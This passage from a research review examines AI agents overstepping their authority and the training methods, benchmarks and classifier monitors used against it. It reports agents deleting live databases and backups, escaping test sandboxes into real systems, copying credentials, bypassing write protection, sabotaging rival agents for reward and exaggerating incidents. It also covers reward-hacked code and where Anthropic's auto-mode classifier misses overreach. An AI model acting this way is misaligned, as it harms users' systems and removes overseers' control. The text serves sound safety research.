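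The Google DeepMind researchers adapted the approach of Li and colleagues to Gemini 3 Flash. Fine-tuning on conversations that showed the desired traits improved results on all four of their alignment tests. Midtraining improved results on most of them, often adding to the gains from fine-tuning. But the researchers spent weeks failing to get midtraining to work, and some attempts severely damaged the model's abilities. Early versions could list the traits but didn't reliably act on them.

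The studies differ in several ways that could explain their results:

| | Li and colleagues | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the documents contain | A spec and the reasons for it | Scenarios in which an AI acts well or badly | A world in which Gemini has certain traits, with reasons |
| What came next | Conversations that follow the spec | Reasoning training with no safety training | Ordinary conversations mixed with ones that display the traits |
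| Effect on tests unlike the training | Large improvement | No consistent difference | Improvement on most tests |

The second row may matter most. Li and colleagues found that the documents alone and the conversations alone both fell well short of the combined result, and OpenAI left out training on good behaviour to isolate the effect of the documents. If reasons mainly help a model interpret examples, they should do little when no examples follow. The amount of later training could also matter, since OpenAI's model had far more opportunity to lose what it had learned from the documents. The studies differed in all of these ways at once, so they can't establish which difference was responsible.

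A developer could use the method for a mail assistant by writing documents explaining that people archive promotions because they no longer need them. Three archived promotions might then suggest a rule about expired offers, which was not in the original list of hypotheses. These studies did not test that kind of inference. It is plainly wrong for an agent to leak company data to save itself, but whether it should archive a newsletter depends on the user.

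### Tying a behaviour to its context

Training data sometimes contain a behaviour that should not spread to other settings. A support desk's mailboxes might show staff deleting almost everything, which is fine only there. With *inoculation prompting*, the training examples include an instruction to behave this way, which is left out when the model is in use. Two teams introduced the method in October 2025, in papers with the same main title.

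Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. Ordinarily the model would learn both habits. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English without that instruction, but still often used capitals. The same method works on emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from narrow training. A model trained on examples of insecure code with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of them learned to write such code but seldom misbehaved elsewhere.

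Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training changes the model as a whole less. Suppose a model normally has a 1% chance of answering in Spanish, and a 90% chance after the instruction. The usual training error, $-\ln p$, is 4.6 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, which leaves little to correct. Two further results support this account. Instructions that didn't describe the behaviour had little effect, even when their wording was similar. An instruction that depended on an invented fact worked only after the researchers taught the model that fact.

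Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tried the method on four other problems. One resembles a misread scope. In a set of restaurant reviews, every review that mentioned ambience had a high score, so a model could learn to score reviews highly just for mentioning it. Telling the model during training to give such reviews higher scores prevented most of the loss in accuracy that this false clue would have caused. In another test, every training example was a program that cheated by handling only the visible test case. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote correct programs more often than it had before training.

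Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing an instruction by measuring, before training, how strongly each candidate brings out the unwanted behaviour. This strength correlated with how well the instruction worked, at between 0.57 and 0.90. Even a one-word change can still matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced a model's tendency to agree with wrong answers, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective.

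The method doesn't remove the behaviour. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained models on harmful advice with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. Without any system prompt, the 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time on average. Restoring the training instruction raised this to 48.1%, and several milder prompts also brought back some of the behaviour.

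A prompt's similarity in wording to the training prompt doesn't reliably predict whether it will bring back the unwanted behavior. Tan and colleagues found that even "You write secure code" could bring out misalignment in a model inoculated in this way. Kwon and colleagues measured how closely each prompt's effect on the model's internal state matched that of the training context. In the 7-billion-parameter models, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the rate of misaligned answers, compared with 0.67 for similarity of text. For a habit of writing in capitals, the figures were 0.90 and −0.24. These correlations don't prove that the internal state causes the relapse, but they suggest that a mail assistant trained to delete freely in one context could start doing so again after an innocent remark about deleting with care.

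Two attempts to build a firmer boundary have had mixed results:

- O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, invented a new token and trained a model on documents describing a special mode, marked by that token, in which AI systems may misbehave. They then trained the model on risky advice in that mode. Outside it, a 120-billion-parameter model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that hadn't read the documents. Ordinary inoculation prompting did at least as well, nearby cues still reactivated the behaviour, and the result didn't hold up reliably in a smaller and a larger model.
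- Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replaced the instruction with a temporary set of weights that produces the unwanted behaviour. They attached it during training and removed it afterwards. This also worked for behaviours that no prompt could bring out, and the basic version left fewer and weaker triggers. It suppressed more of the wanted behaviour too, and the differences between methods were uncertain.

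### Rewarding an agent for staying in scope

Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't teach it to limit its own authority. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by offering models three narrow tools and three more powerful ones, any of which could do the task. After standard safety training for agents, Qwen2.5-7B's score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the share of tasks in which it used a needlessly powerful tool rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

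The direct remedy is to subtract something from the reward when an agent oversteps. In Shen's version, the training reward is

$$R_{\text{task}}(\tau) - \lambda I(\tau),$$

where $\tau$ is everything the agent did, and $I(\tau)$ is 1 if it broke any limit along the way and 0 otherwise. The penalty $\lambda$ has to exceed the extra reward that a violation can earn. If the best permitted strategy earns 0.6 and overreach earns 1, any penalty above 0.4 makes the permitted strategy better. Because the penalty is the same for one violation or ten, though, an agent that has already overstepped has no further reason to hold back.

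Shen set $\lambda$ to 1 and trained a model on tasks with limited resources. On 32 unfamiliar tasks, where the agent had to keep its evidence up to date as the work changed, the model finished without a violation 89.1% of the time, compared with 53.1% for a model trained on the task reward alone. Both models did all the required work, so the improvement didn't come from doing less. The trained model also adapted when Shen expanded its authorisation, which matters because an agent that ignored new permissions would underreach.

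An agent trained with only a penalty can easily learn to do nothing. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) removed the reward for success in one experiment, and the success rate fell to zero in every run. They call this the *inaction trap*. The reward for finishing the task has to remain the agent's main reason to act, and the penalty should affect only how it does the task.

A reward for success alone can't teach a model the intended limits of its task. A common training method has the model attempt a task several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Suppose a mail assistant makes four attempts at tidying an inbox. All four succeed, but two of them also search the user's bank statements. Every attempt gets a reward of 1, so none differs from the average and the model learns nothing. If searching the statements reduces an attempt's reward by 1, the rewards are 1, 1, 0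 and 0, and training favours the two attempts that left the statements alone.

Li and Shi recommend penalising specific forbidden acts instead of a lack of progress, since the easiest way to avoid unproductive steps is to take none. They also recommend rewarding the permitted alternative and demonstrating it to the agent a few times early on. A small model trained this way to work in a command line took 0.66 harmful actions per task, compared with 3.71 for one that had learned only from success. It also took about three times as many productive actions. Success rates were low for both, at 10% and 12%, and the difference is within the variation between runs.

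A less obvious problem is deciding how much authority a task needs. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, scored actions on six kinds of risk: changing things, running code, reaching outside the environment, reading secrets, affecting many things at once, and leaving lasting effects. For each task $x$, they set a level $\mathbf{z}_{\text{req}}(x)$ that is sufficient on each scale, and penalised only what exceeded it:

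$$\Delta(\tau,x) = \max\big(\mathbf{z}_\tau - \mathbf{z}_{\text{req}}(x),\, \mathbf{0}\big).$$

Here $\mathbf{z}_\tau$ is the highest level the agent reached on each scale. If the task is to read a bug report and suggest a fix, changing a file counts as excess. The agent earns nothing extra by using less authority than the sufficient level, so this term gives it no reason to avoid necessary steps.

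After 1,500 training tasks, Qwen3.5-4B completed 98.5% of its test runs safely, up from 64.4%. Runs that succeeded while using excess authority fell from 4.6% to 0.8%, so most of the improvement came from completing more tasks. These results are from the best of three training runs. On a smaller test, this run reached 97.6%, while the other two reached only about 86%.

The restraint carried over to new kinds of task in the same test environment, where all 1,020 of the trained model's runs were safe, compared with 689 of the original's. It transferred less well to tests that other researchers had built. The trained model used needlessly powerful tools 45.0% of the time on Yang and colleagues' tests, and the original did so 45.2% of the time. Telling the models to prefer limited tools reduced the trained model's rate to 37.9% and the original's to 41.2%, so the training had improved the model's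 response to the instruction while barely changing what it did unprompted. Tu and Tu then trained it on 400 more tasks, half of them modelled on these tests. Its rate fell to 38.1% without the instruction and 26.7% with it, and it succeeded slightly more often than before.

Yang and colleagues trained models with demonstrations and a reward that penalised using a powerful tool before trying the narrower ones. The narrow tools sometimes failed temporarily, so the models also had to learn to try again. For Qwen3-8B, use of needlessly powerful tools fell from 64.9% to 27.0%. Scores for general knowledge, mathematics and choosing tools hardly changed. But a narrow tool was always sufficient in their tests, so a model that never used a powerful one would have scored perfectly. The results don't show whether the trained models would still use a powerful tool when a task required it.

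Examples, as well as rewards, can teach a model how much authority a task needs. When an agent hands part of a job to a second agent, it has to choose the second agent's permissions. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) points out that a record of successful work is a poor guide to those permissions, because it shows which files an agent opened but not which ones it needed. The paper's method uses written procedures that list the tools and files for each step. A teacher model follows a procedure while delegating its steps. The model being trained sees the resulting examples without the procedure, so it has to infer the permissions from the task.

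After this training, the share of permissions granted by Qwen3.5-35B-A3B that were appropriate rose from 59.9% to 73.3% for tools and from 35.4% to 59.5% for files. The model also completed more tasks, 56.6% compared with 45.0% before, so it had not simply withheld what its helpers needed. Training on the same amount of general tool-use data instead reduced the accuracy of both kinds of permission.

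### Scope, values and traits

Only some of these methods have been tested on what an agent is permitted to do:

| Method | What the experiments tested | Scope of action? |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret training | Which goal an agent pursues in mazes | No |
| Model spec midtraining | Preferences, traits and harmful acts by agents | Only for acts that are plainly wrong |
| Inoculation prompting | Languages, cheating, agreement with users, misaligned answers | No |
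| Penalties for violations | Resource limits, rules of procedure, harmful commands | Yes |
| Penalties for excess authority | Choice of tools and actions | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on permissions for each step | Tools and files given to other agents | Yes |

The experiments on scope are recent, and most used models with between 4 and 35 billion parameters. They also leave out the hardest part of inferring a mandate from examples, which is discovering what the user permits. Shen's instructions stated the limits, so the model only had to obey them. Tu and Tu, Yang and colleagues, and *From Procedures to Permissions* treat the actions a task needs as permitted and any others as excess. That is a sensible default, but a user may permit unsubscribing when archiving would be enough, or forbid a step the task requires.

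A closer test would use pairs of users who archive the same three promotions but want different things. In some pairs, an earlier remark or the way each user chose the messages would give the model some evidence of the difference. In others, there would be no such evidence, and the model would have to ask. The model would lose reward for each newsletter it archived against the user's wishes, each one it wrongly left in the inbox, and each needless question. Each part of this test appears in the studies described here, but no single study combines them.

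## Testing whether agents stay within the intended scope

A test of whether a model stays in scope can mislead if it states the limit. Suppose a developer tells a mail assistant to archive promotions and leave newsletters alone, then counts the newsletters it archives. A low count is evidence that the assistant obeys a stated rule, but only weak evidence of what it would do for a user who archived three promotions and said "carry on like this". If the developer leaves the limit out, though, somebody has to decide which actions count as overreach, and a reasonable person might disagree with that decision.

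### When the prompt states the boundary

Qu and colleagues ran into this problem while building OverEager-Gen, a system that generates test scenarios for coding agents. They wrote 76 scenarios in two versions, identical except that one prompt included a block of text setting out what the user consented to. These are the shares of scenarios in which Claude Code overreached:

| Model running in Claude Code | With the consent block | Without it |
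|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

A test that used only the first version would have found almost no overreach. But the researchers picked these scenarios by hand, and when they repeated the MiniMax test with another random seed, the overreach rate without the block was 6.6%. Their full benchmark has 500 scenarios and varies several other things at once, such as prompt style and the number of distracting files. On that benchmark, GLM-4.6 overreached in 14.4% of scenarios with no stated limit and 11.8% of those with an explicit one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So a test that states the boundary can miss most of the overreach in some scenarios, though stating it may make little difference on average.

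In the folder-tidying task described earlier, one of the five files is a backup containing the only copy of a live system's passwords. Removing the junk counts towards success, and deleting the backup sets off a "trap". Three of the four agent products that the researchers tried on this task deleted the backup.

A scenario enters the benchmark only if it distinguishes careful agents from careless ones. Qu and colleagues test each scenario with three scripted agents, one cautious, one moderate and one overeager. Each agent must set off every trap that the more cautious agents set off, and the overeager agent must set off at least one that the cautious agent avoids. It must also be possible to finish the task without setting off any traps. Of 505 candidate scenarios, 500 passed, and the other five were duplicates.

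The researchers then made about 7,500 runs with four agent products and six models. Three of the models ran in all four products:

| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

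The first three tend to proceed, while OpenHands tends to ask whether to continue. OpenHands overreached by far the least, even though it completed slightly more tasks. The researchers had switched off the products' confirmation prompts, so nobody was approving individual steps. The same model could overreach in 1% or 28% of runs depending on the harness, so a developer can't learn much from a rate for the model alone.

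The rate of overreach also doesn't show how serious the mistakes are. Claude Code overreached about twice as often with Sonnet 4.6 as with GLM-4.6, but it set off 14 of the most serious traps with Sonnet and 39 with GLM.

### Tests built from real incidents

Overreach has already done damage outside tests. Qu and colleagues cite an agent from the coding company Replit that destroyed more than 1,200 records in 2025, and an agent in the code editor Cursor that erased the live database and backup of the company PocketOS in 2026. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, describes two cases disclosed in July 2026. During cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's models reached real systems they had been told they could not reach, and compromised three outside organisations. Anthropic said the models wrongly believed that everything they could access was meant to be in scope. OpenAI reported that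 its models had escaped an isolated test environment and got into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) summarise several less dramatic cases that developers found through their own monitoring. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had copied access credentials to another machine to restart a stalled job, when the user had only asked it to keep the job alive. Anthropic reported that, in rare cases, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get around restrictions to finish a task. Moonshot AI described its model Kimi K3 as excessively proactive when a user's intent was unclear.

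Such reports show what can happen but not how often, since few people write up the runs that went well. Zhang and colleagues built a test, AuthorizationBench, from 44 documented cases. For each case they recorded the user's instruction, what would count as finishing the task, and which actions had gone beyond the task. They then used language models to produce 242 variations that changed the setting, the stakes or the source of pressure on the agent, giving 286 tasks in all. The agent can contact a simulated user, who is instructed to refuse anything out of scope and never to volunteer where the limit is.

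The researchers ran four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents overreached in 19.2% of them, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations. Completing the task didn't show that an agent had stayed within scope, since 19.1% of completed runs included overreach. A single clean run didn't show that an agent would reliably stay within scope either. When they repeated 30 of the tasks three times in every combination, the agent overreached at least once in 24.3% of cases.

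More reasoning barely changed the overall rate, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort, but its effect varied by model. GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5 got worse, from 16.2% to 19.6%.

The stakes also made little difference. In 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the forbidden action did direct harm, agents overreached 17.9% of the time in the harmful versions and 20.8% in the others, a difference that could be due to chance. An agent following the decision rule for acting or asking would weigh the possible loss, so it should have been much more careful in the harmful versions. Ordinary pressures, such as a permitted route that takes more steps, led to more overreach (23.5%) than malicious instructions planted in the agent's materials (17.6%).

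These figures don't estimate how often agents overreach in everyday use, because every task was derived from a case in which an agent overreached. They may also undercount overreach within the test, since only actions listed in advance count.

### Does asking prevent overreach?

In AuthorizationBench, overreach was lower in runs where the agent consulted the user before finishing (14.0%) than in the rest (21.6%). This association doesn't establish that asking keeps agents in scope.

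The agents chose when to ask, so the runs where they asked may differ in other ways from the runs where they didn't. If the limit is easier to notice in some tasks, agents could be both more likely to ask and less likely to overstep in those tasks. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and domain, but not for differences between individual tasks.

The order of events is another reason for doubt. In 214 of the 313 overreaching runs in which the agent asked a question (68.4%), every question came after the first overreach, too late to prevent it. The simulated user was also unusually reliable, and a busy person might have approved some of the proposals it refused. A fairer test would use the same tasks and let the agent contact the user in a randomly chosen half of the runs.

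### When the boundary blocks the only route

Agents in AuthorizationBench could always finish without overreaching. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) removed that option. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent checks the security of a web application for the application's owner. The agent can get a hidden code only by breaking a limit stated in its instructions, so an agent that submits the code must have overreached. In one task, the agent has an ordinary account on a helpdesk system and has to find out whether that account can read a restricted ticket. The agent can get the code only by changing who owns a ticket, which the instructions forbid. It should try the permitted checks and then stop.

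The researchers also ran each task with no limit, to measure skill separately. Across eight models, skill ranged from 12.2% to 81.1%, and the share of restricted runs that stayed in scope from 34.4% to 86.7%. The two don't go together in any simple way:

| Model | Completed the task with no limit | Stayed in scope with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.1% | 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.1% | 34.4% |
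| Trinity Large Thinking | 12.2% | 86.7% |

Trinity's high score may owe more to weakness than to restraint, because a model that gets nowhere seldom reaches the boundary.

Checking only the codes that agents submitted would have missed most of the violations. Those codes showed 227 violations, and a language model that read the full records of the other runs identified 331 more, including 46 runs in which the agent found the code but never submitted it. The model was somewhat too strict, since a human expert who checked 50 of the runs it flagged confirmed only 36. Correcting for this raises the range of in-scope rates to between 38.1% and 95.6%.

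A formal list of rules worked no better on average than a casual sentence. These rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary work, where agents usually have a permitted way to reach the goal. The hidden codes also look like those in hacking competitions, so some agents may have treated the task as a game.

ScopeBench measures whether agents obey under pressure, and the pressure seems to matter a great deal. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave three models cases that a written policy settled, and each model's balanced accuracy was at least 97.3%.

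### Permitted by the system but not assigned

The agents that Kanchi studied also knew their assignments, but they had technical permission to go beyond them. Two copies of a model each prepare a software release on shared machines before a deadline, and a written record assigns each agent its own release. Each can cancel or restart the other's work, as staff often can when a company grants access by role.

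Kanchi varied three things: whether an agent's reward depended on beating the other, whether its menu of possible actions listed interfering with the other's release, and whether it was told what interfering would achieve. Out of 52 runs in each condition, these are the numbers in which an agent interfered:

| Reward | Interference in the menu | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
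| Independent | Not listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Listed, with its effect | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Competitive | Not listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Competitive | Listed | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Competitive | Listed, with its effect | 18 | 52 | 48 |

In every row, the agents had the tools to interfere, so access alone was not enough to make them do so. In 88% of the acts of interference, the agent's written reasoning mentioned its reward or its standing relative to its rival, so it was more likely pursuing an advantage than mistaking a listed action for a permitted one. A developer could still make overreach more likely without changing any permissions, for instance by putting "Delete all promotions (frees 4 GB)" in a mail assistant's menu.

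Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, never interfered in a combined 100 runs, although Opus may have recognised that it was being tested. About 88% of their stated reasons concerned harm or fairness, and only about 28% concerned whose work it was. A model that holds back mainly to avoid harm may not hold back when it sees no harm, as happened when an agent deleted Emily's unimportant promotions.

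Staying in scope doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. In a second setting, two agents handled security incidents and competed for a limited resource. Kanchi blocked every action on the other agent's incident, but an agent could still exaggerate the severity of its own incident to get the resource sooner. In one run, this made the other agent miss its deadline. The exaggeration was within the agent's assignment, so a test of scope would not have counted it as a violation.

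### Low scores that don't show restraint

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result to Trinity's on ScopeBench, from a larger test of 648 tasks. The tasks' limits come from unstated professional norms and the rules of the environment, and sometimes from an explicit prohibition in the instructions. For example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email might overreach by searching private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. The most capable of the 13 models overreached in 43% to 61% of runs. Llama 4 Maverick did so in 2.9%, but it completed only 26.9% of its tasks.

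Changing the harness could create the same false impression of improvement. With a harness that plans before acting, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's overreach fell from 61% to 8%, but the success rate among runs that stayed in scope also fell, from 94% to 23%.

The high rates partly reflect how the tasks were chosen. Cao and colleagues kept a task only if two trial models overreached in at least two of eight attempts, so the benchmark favours tempting tasks. One of those trial models was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which may partly explain why it had the highest rate. A language model wrote the boundaries, and when a person checked 20 of the tasks, only 70% had a workable route within scope. Even so, for 86% of the tasks that the researchers analysed, at least one model finished without overreaching, so most of the overreach was avoidable.

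An agent may also behave well because it has noticed that it is being tested. To reduce this risk, Lim and Neo start from real coding sessions. They cut each session off partway through, then have another model play the user and steer the agent towards a situation where it might overreach. A judging model rated the continued sessions about as realistic as the originals. The agents voiced suspicion of a test in only five of 900 such sessions, though an agent could be suspicious without mentioning it.

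Average overreach was mild for the three models tested, between 1.38 and 1.53 on a scale from 1 to 10. But the rates of particular behaviours ranged from 1% to 94%, depending mostly on the situation. An overall rate of overreach therefore depends at least as much on which situations the tester chose as on the model.

Lim and Neo also show that stating a boundary can help explain why a model crossed it. All three models sometimes got around the write protection on a file. After an explicit prohibition, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped entirely, which suggests that they had misjudged the limit. Kimi K3 continued, so clearer instructions would not be enough for it.

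### Who decides where the boundary is

Each of these tests needs an answer key, and people don't fully agree on what it should be. For DelegationBench, three computer science students read 156 short scenarios and decided whether an agent should act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Their agreement on whether the agent should act at all was 0.543, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

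The students were also more relaxed about scope than the models. In each of 12 pairs of scenarios, one user requests an action and the other requests something narrower. For example, one user asks to move a meeting to 3 pm, while the other only asks about conflicts in the calendar. When the request was narrower, the models became 78 to 100 percentage points less likely to move the meeting or take the equivalent action. Among the students, votes for acting fell only from 80.6% to 52.8%, and a majority still favoured acting in 8 of the 12 cases. A tester who counts every unrequested action as overreach would be stricter than these students. But the calendar wasn't theirs, and people may accept actions in a hypothetical scenario that would annoy them in practice.

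Matching the answer key doesn't prove good judgement either. Pochampally wrote a rule that looks for certain risky words, and it agreed with the students more often than eight of the ten models did. Yet the rule's answer changed in only 9 of 48 pairs of cases that differed in an important feature. The models also asked less often when they had to do the task than when they judged a proposed action, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. A test should therefore give the agent real tools and let it act.

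Two other tests record excessive caution. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) scores both acting when the agent should ask and asking when it should act, on the grounds that an agent tuned to avoid only one of these errors becomes either unsafe or unusable. *FORTIS* (2026) takes the least powerful tools that suffice as the boundary. It labels choices that are too weak for the task, but leaves them out of its main failure rate. Here is how the main tests compare:

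| Test | Source of the boundary | Human agreement | Is underreach scored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues | Designers' list of traps | 0.73 between two people, on 50 runs | Unfinished tasks only |
| Zhang and colleagues | Documented cases | One person matched the automatic judge on 97 of 100 runs | Unfinished tasks only |
| Caldwell and colleagues | A limit stated in the instructions | 0.64 among five people; unanimous on 68 of 100 runs | No |
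| Kanchi | A written assignment | Not needed, since ownership is on record | Unfinished tasks only |
| Cao and colleagues | Norms and rules written down by a language model | Not measured | Unfinished tasks only |
| Pochampally | Majority of three students | 0.54 | Yes, including needless questions |
| *SteerBench-Work* | The benchmark's owner | 0.69 among three people | Yes, including needless questions |

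The agreement figures use different statistics and cover different judgements, so they are only roughly comparable. The two people who checked Qu and colleagues' runs could also see the automatic verdict, which may have raised their agreement. Still, agreement was lowest in DelegationBench, where people had to decide for themselves how much a request covered, as an agent must when it infers a mandate.

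None of these tests uses examples to convey the intended scope. The experiment with earlier requests in email and coding comes closest, but it pooled histories of different lengths and did not vary how the requests came about.

### A test that gives the agent examples

A test of inference from examples could vary how many the agent sees and how the user came to choose them. Suppose a mailbox holds 1,000 promotions among 5,000 pieces of bulk mail, and before seeing any examples the agent thinks it equally likely that the user wants only the promotions archived or all the bulk mail. If every example is a promotion, the probability that the agent may archive a newsletter should be:

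| Number of examples | The user picked them at random from everything they want archived | The user took whatever was at the top of the inbox |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 50% |

The tester can show the agent the same promotions in both cases and change only the log of what the user did. An agent that reasons well should leave the newsletters alone in the first case and ask about them in the second. In a third version, the user says they chose the examples to teach the agent, which should then narrow the scope even faster.

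This part of the test would show whether an agent takes account of selection, but not whether it gets the scope right. To test that, the tester needs real users with real mailboxes. Each user would first mark a few hundred messages to show which ones the assistant may archive, which it may delete and which it should ask about. The user would then produce examples in one of the three ways. With this design, the user judges where the boundary lies, rather than a designer or a panel of students. If users marked the messages again a week later, the tester could see which cases they had no settled view about and score those separately.

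Answers taken from old approval logs would be easier to collect but less reliable. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, found that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and deadlines instead of what people want.

The agent would use real tools on a copy of the mailbox. The test would separately count the messages it wrongly archived or deleted, the messages it wrongly left, and the unnecessary questions it asked. In some runs, the user should state the limits outright. If an agent does well in those runs but badly in runs with examples, the problem is inference. If it does badly in both, it may be ignoring limits that it understands.

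Testing four different numbers of examples and three ways of choosing them requires 12 conditions. Reliably detecting a rise in overreach from 10% to 20% takes about 200 independent runs per condition, or 2,400 in total, about a third as many as in AuthorizationBench. The total would have to be larger if each user supplied several runs, because that user's mailbox and habits would affect all of them.

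## Checking each action against what the user authorised

Tests can measure how often an agent oversteps, but they don't stop it from overstepping once people are using it. One safeguard is to have a second model judge, before each action runs, whether the user authorised it. The best-documented case is auto mode, a setting in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. In manual mode, the user has to approve most commands and file changes, but in auto mode a model called the *classifier* makes those decisions.

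Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example of what the classifier should stop. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A *branch* is a separate line of work on a software project, and it can have copies on both the user's computer and a shared server. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those matching a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Auto mode would block this command because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible.

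### What the classifier reads

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's past and proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its actions. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent can't get an action approved by arguing for it, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly agreed earlier.

When Anthropic added the explanations and results to the classifier's input, the classifier got worse at catching overreach. Given only the actions, it caught the most overreach, but it also blocked things the user had plainly asked for, because it couldn't see what the user had said.

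If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, a classifier that doesn't see results can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it. Later versions give the classifier some of the missing information. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, it now also reads the project's standing instructions. Before a command that would discard unsaved changes to a project, it is told whether there are any.

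The agent can generally read files and edit those in the project folder without a check by the classifier, partly because users can review such edits afterwards. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, need the classifier's approval.

### How it reads a request

Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, even if it serves the user's goal. For example, "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, so it doesn't authorise a fix.

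Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* sets out how the current rules combine:

1. The classifier always blocks a few kinds of action, such as sending private data outside the organisation, even if the user asks for them.
2. It also blocks a longer list of destructive or risky actions, but exceptions and the user's intent can lift these blocks.
3. Listed exceptions allow specific actions that would otherwise match that longer list.
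4. A message from the user lifts a remaining block if it directly and specifically describes the exact action.

The classifier blocks a risky action unless the user specifically authorised it, a standard close to what lawyers call express authority. A general request such as "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a *force-push*, which overwrites a project's shared history, but "force-push this branch" does.

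Users can also narrow the scope as they work. If a user says "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until a later message lifts the limit, and the agent can't lift it by deciding that a condition has been met. But the classifier rereads the conversation each time, so compacting the conversation can erase the limit. This may be how Summer Yue's agent lost its instruction to wait. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for any limit that has to last.

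A similar problem arises when the agent hands part of its job to a second agent. The first agent's instructions then take the place of the user's messages, so everything in them looks authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the instructions before the second agent starts.

### Two stages and their error rates

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reviews the same information with step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic measured both on real actions by its own employees' agents:

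| | Ordinary actions blocked (of 10,000) | Overreaching actions missed (of 52) |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage releases about 810 of the 850 ordinary actions that the first would block, but it also releases about a tenth of the overreaching ones. The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it is based on only about nine misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic has since replaced Sonnet 4.6 with Sonnet 5 as the classifier's usual model, so the current rates may differ.

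When the classifier blocks an action, the agent has to look for a safer approach and not try to get around the block. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. A mistaken block therefore usually leads to only one retry.

A refusal is a rather unreliable negative example for the agent. If one action in 1,000 were overreach, the classifier would stop about 8 overreaching actions and about 40 harmless ones in every 10,000. Most refusals in recent versions also contain only the message "Blocked by classifier", so an agent that receives one after trying to delete branches can't tell whether the problem was the shared server, the number of branches or deletion itself.

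### Why the classifier misses overreach

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but treated something the user had said or approved as covering more than it did. For example, it took a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to a project) as permission to force-push. In other cases, it took the user's approval of one action as approval of a later, similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

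The classifier infers scope from examples, just as the agent does. A user who approved one force-push might have meant to allow only that one, any force-push to that branch, or any force-push in the project. The classifier may weigh these possibilities more carefully than the agent, but it can't recover information the user never gave.

### Clear permissions and vague ones

Models can judge authorisation very well when the permission is written down. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept each operation the same and changed only the evidence of permission. For example, a refund might be allowed while a delegation is active and forbidden after the user withdraws it. Two of the eight reviewing systems they tested judged all 160 cases correctly. A third, trained to detect harmful content, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations, so general safety training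 did not replace the need to read the permission.

Adding another reviewer can make the check too strict. In a separate test with 1,215 formal access requests, requiring a second model's approval blocked the one request the first model had wrongly approved, but also blocked 171 legitimate requests.

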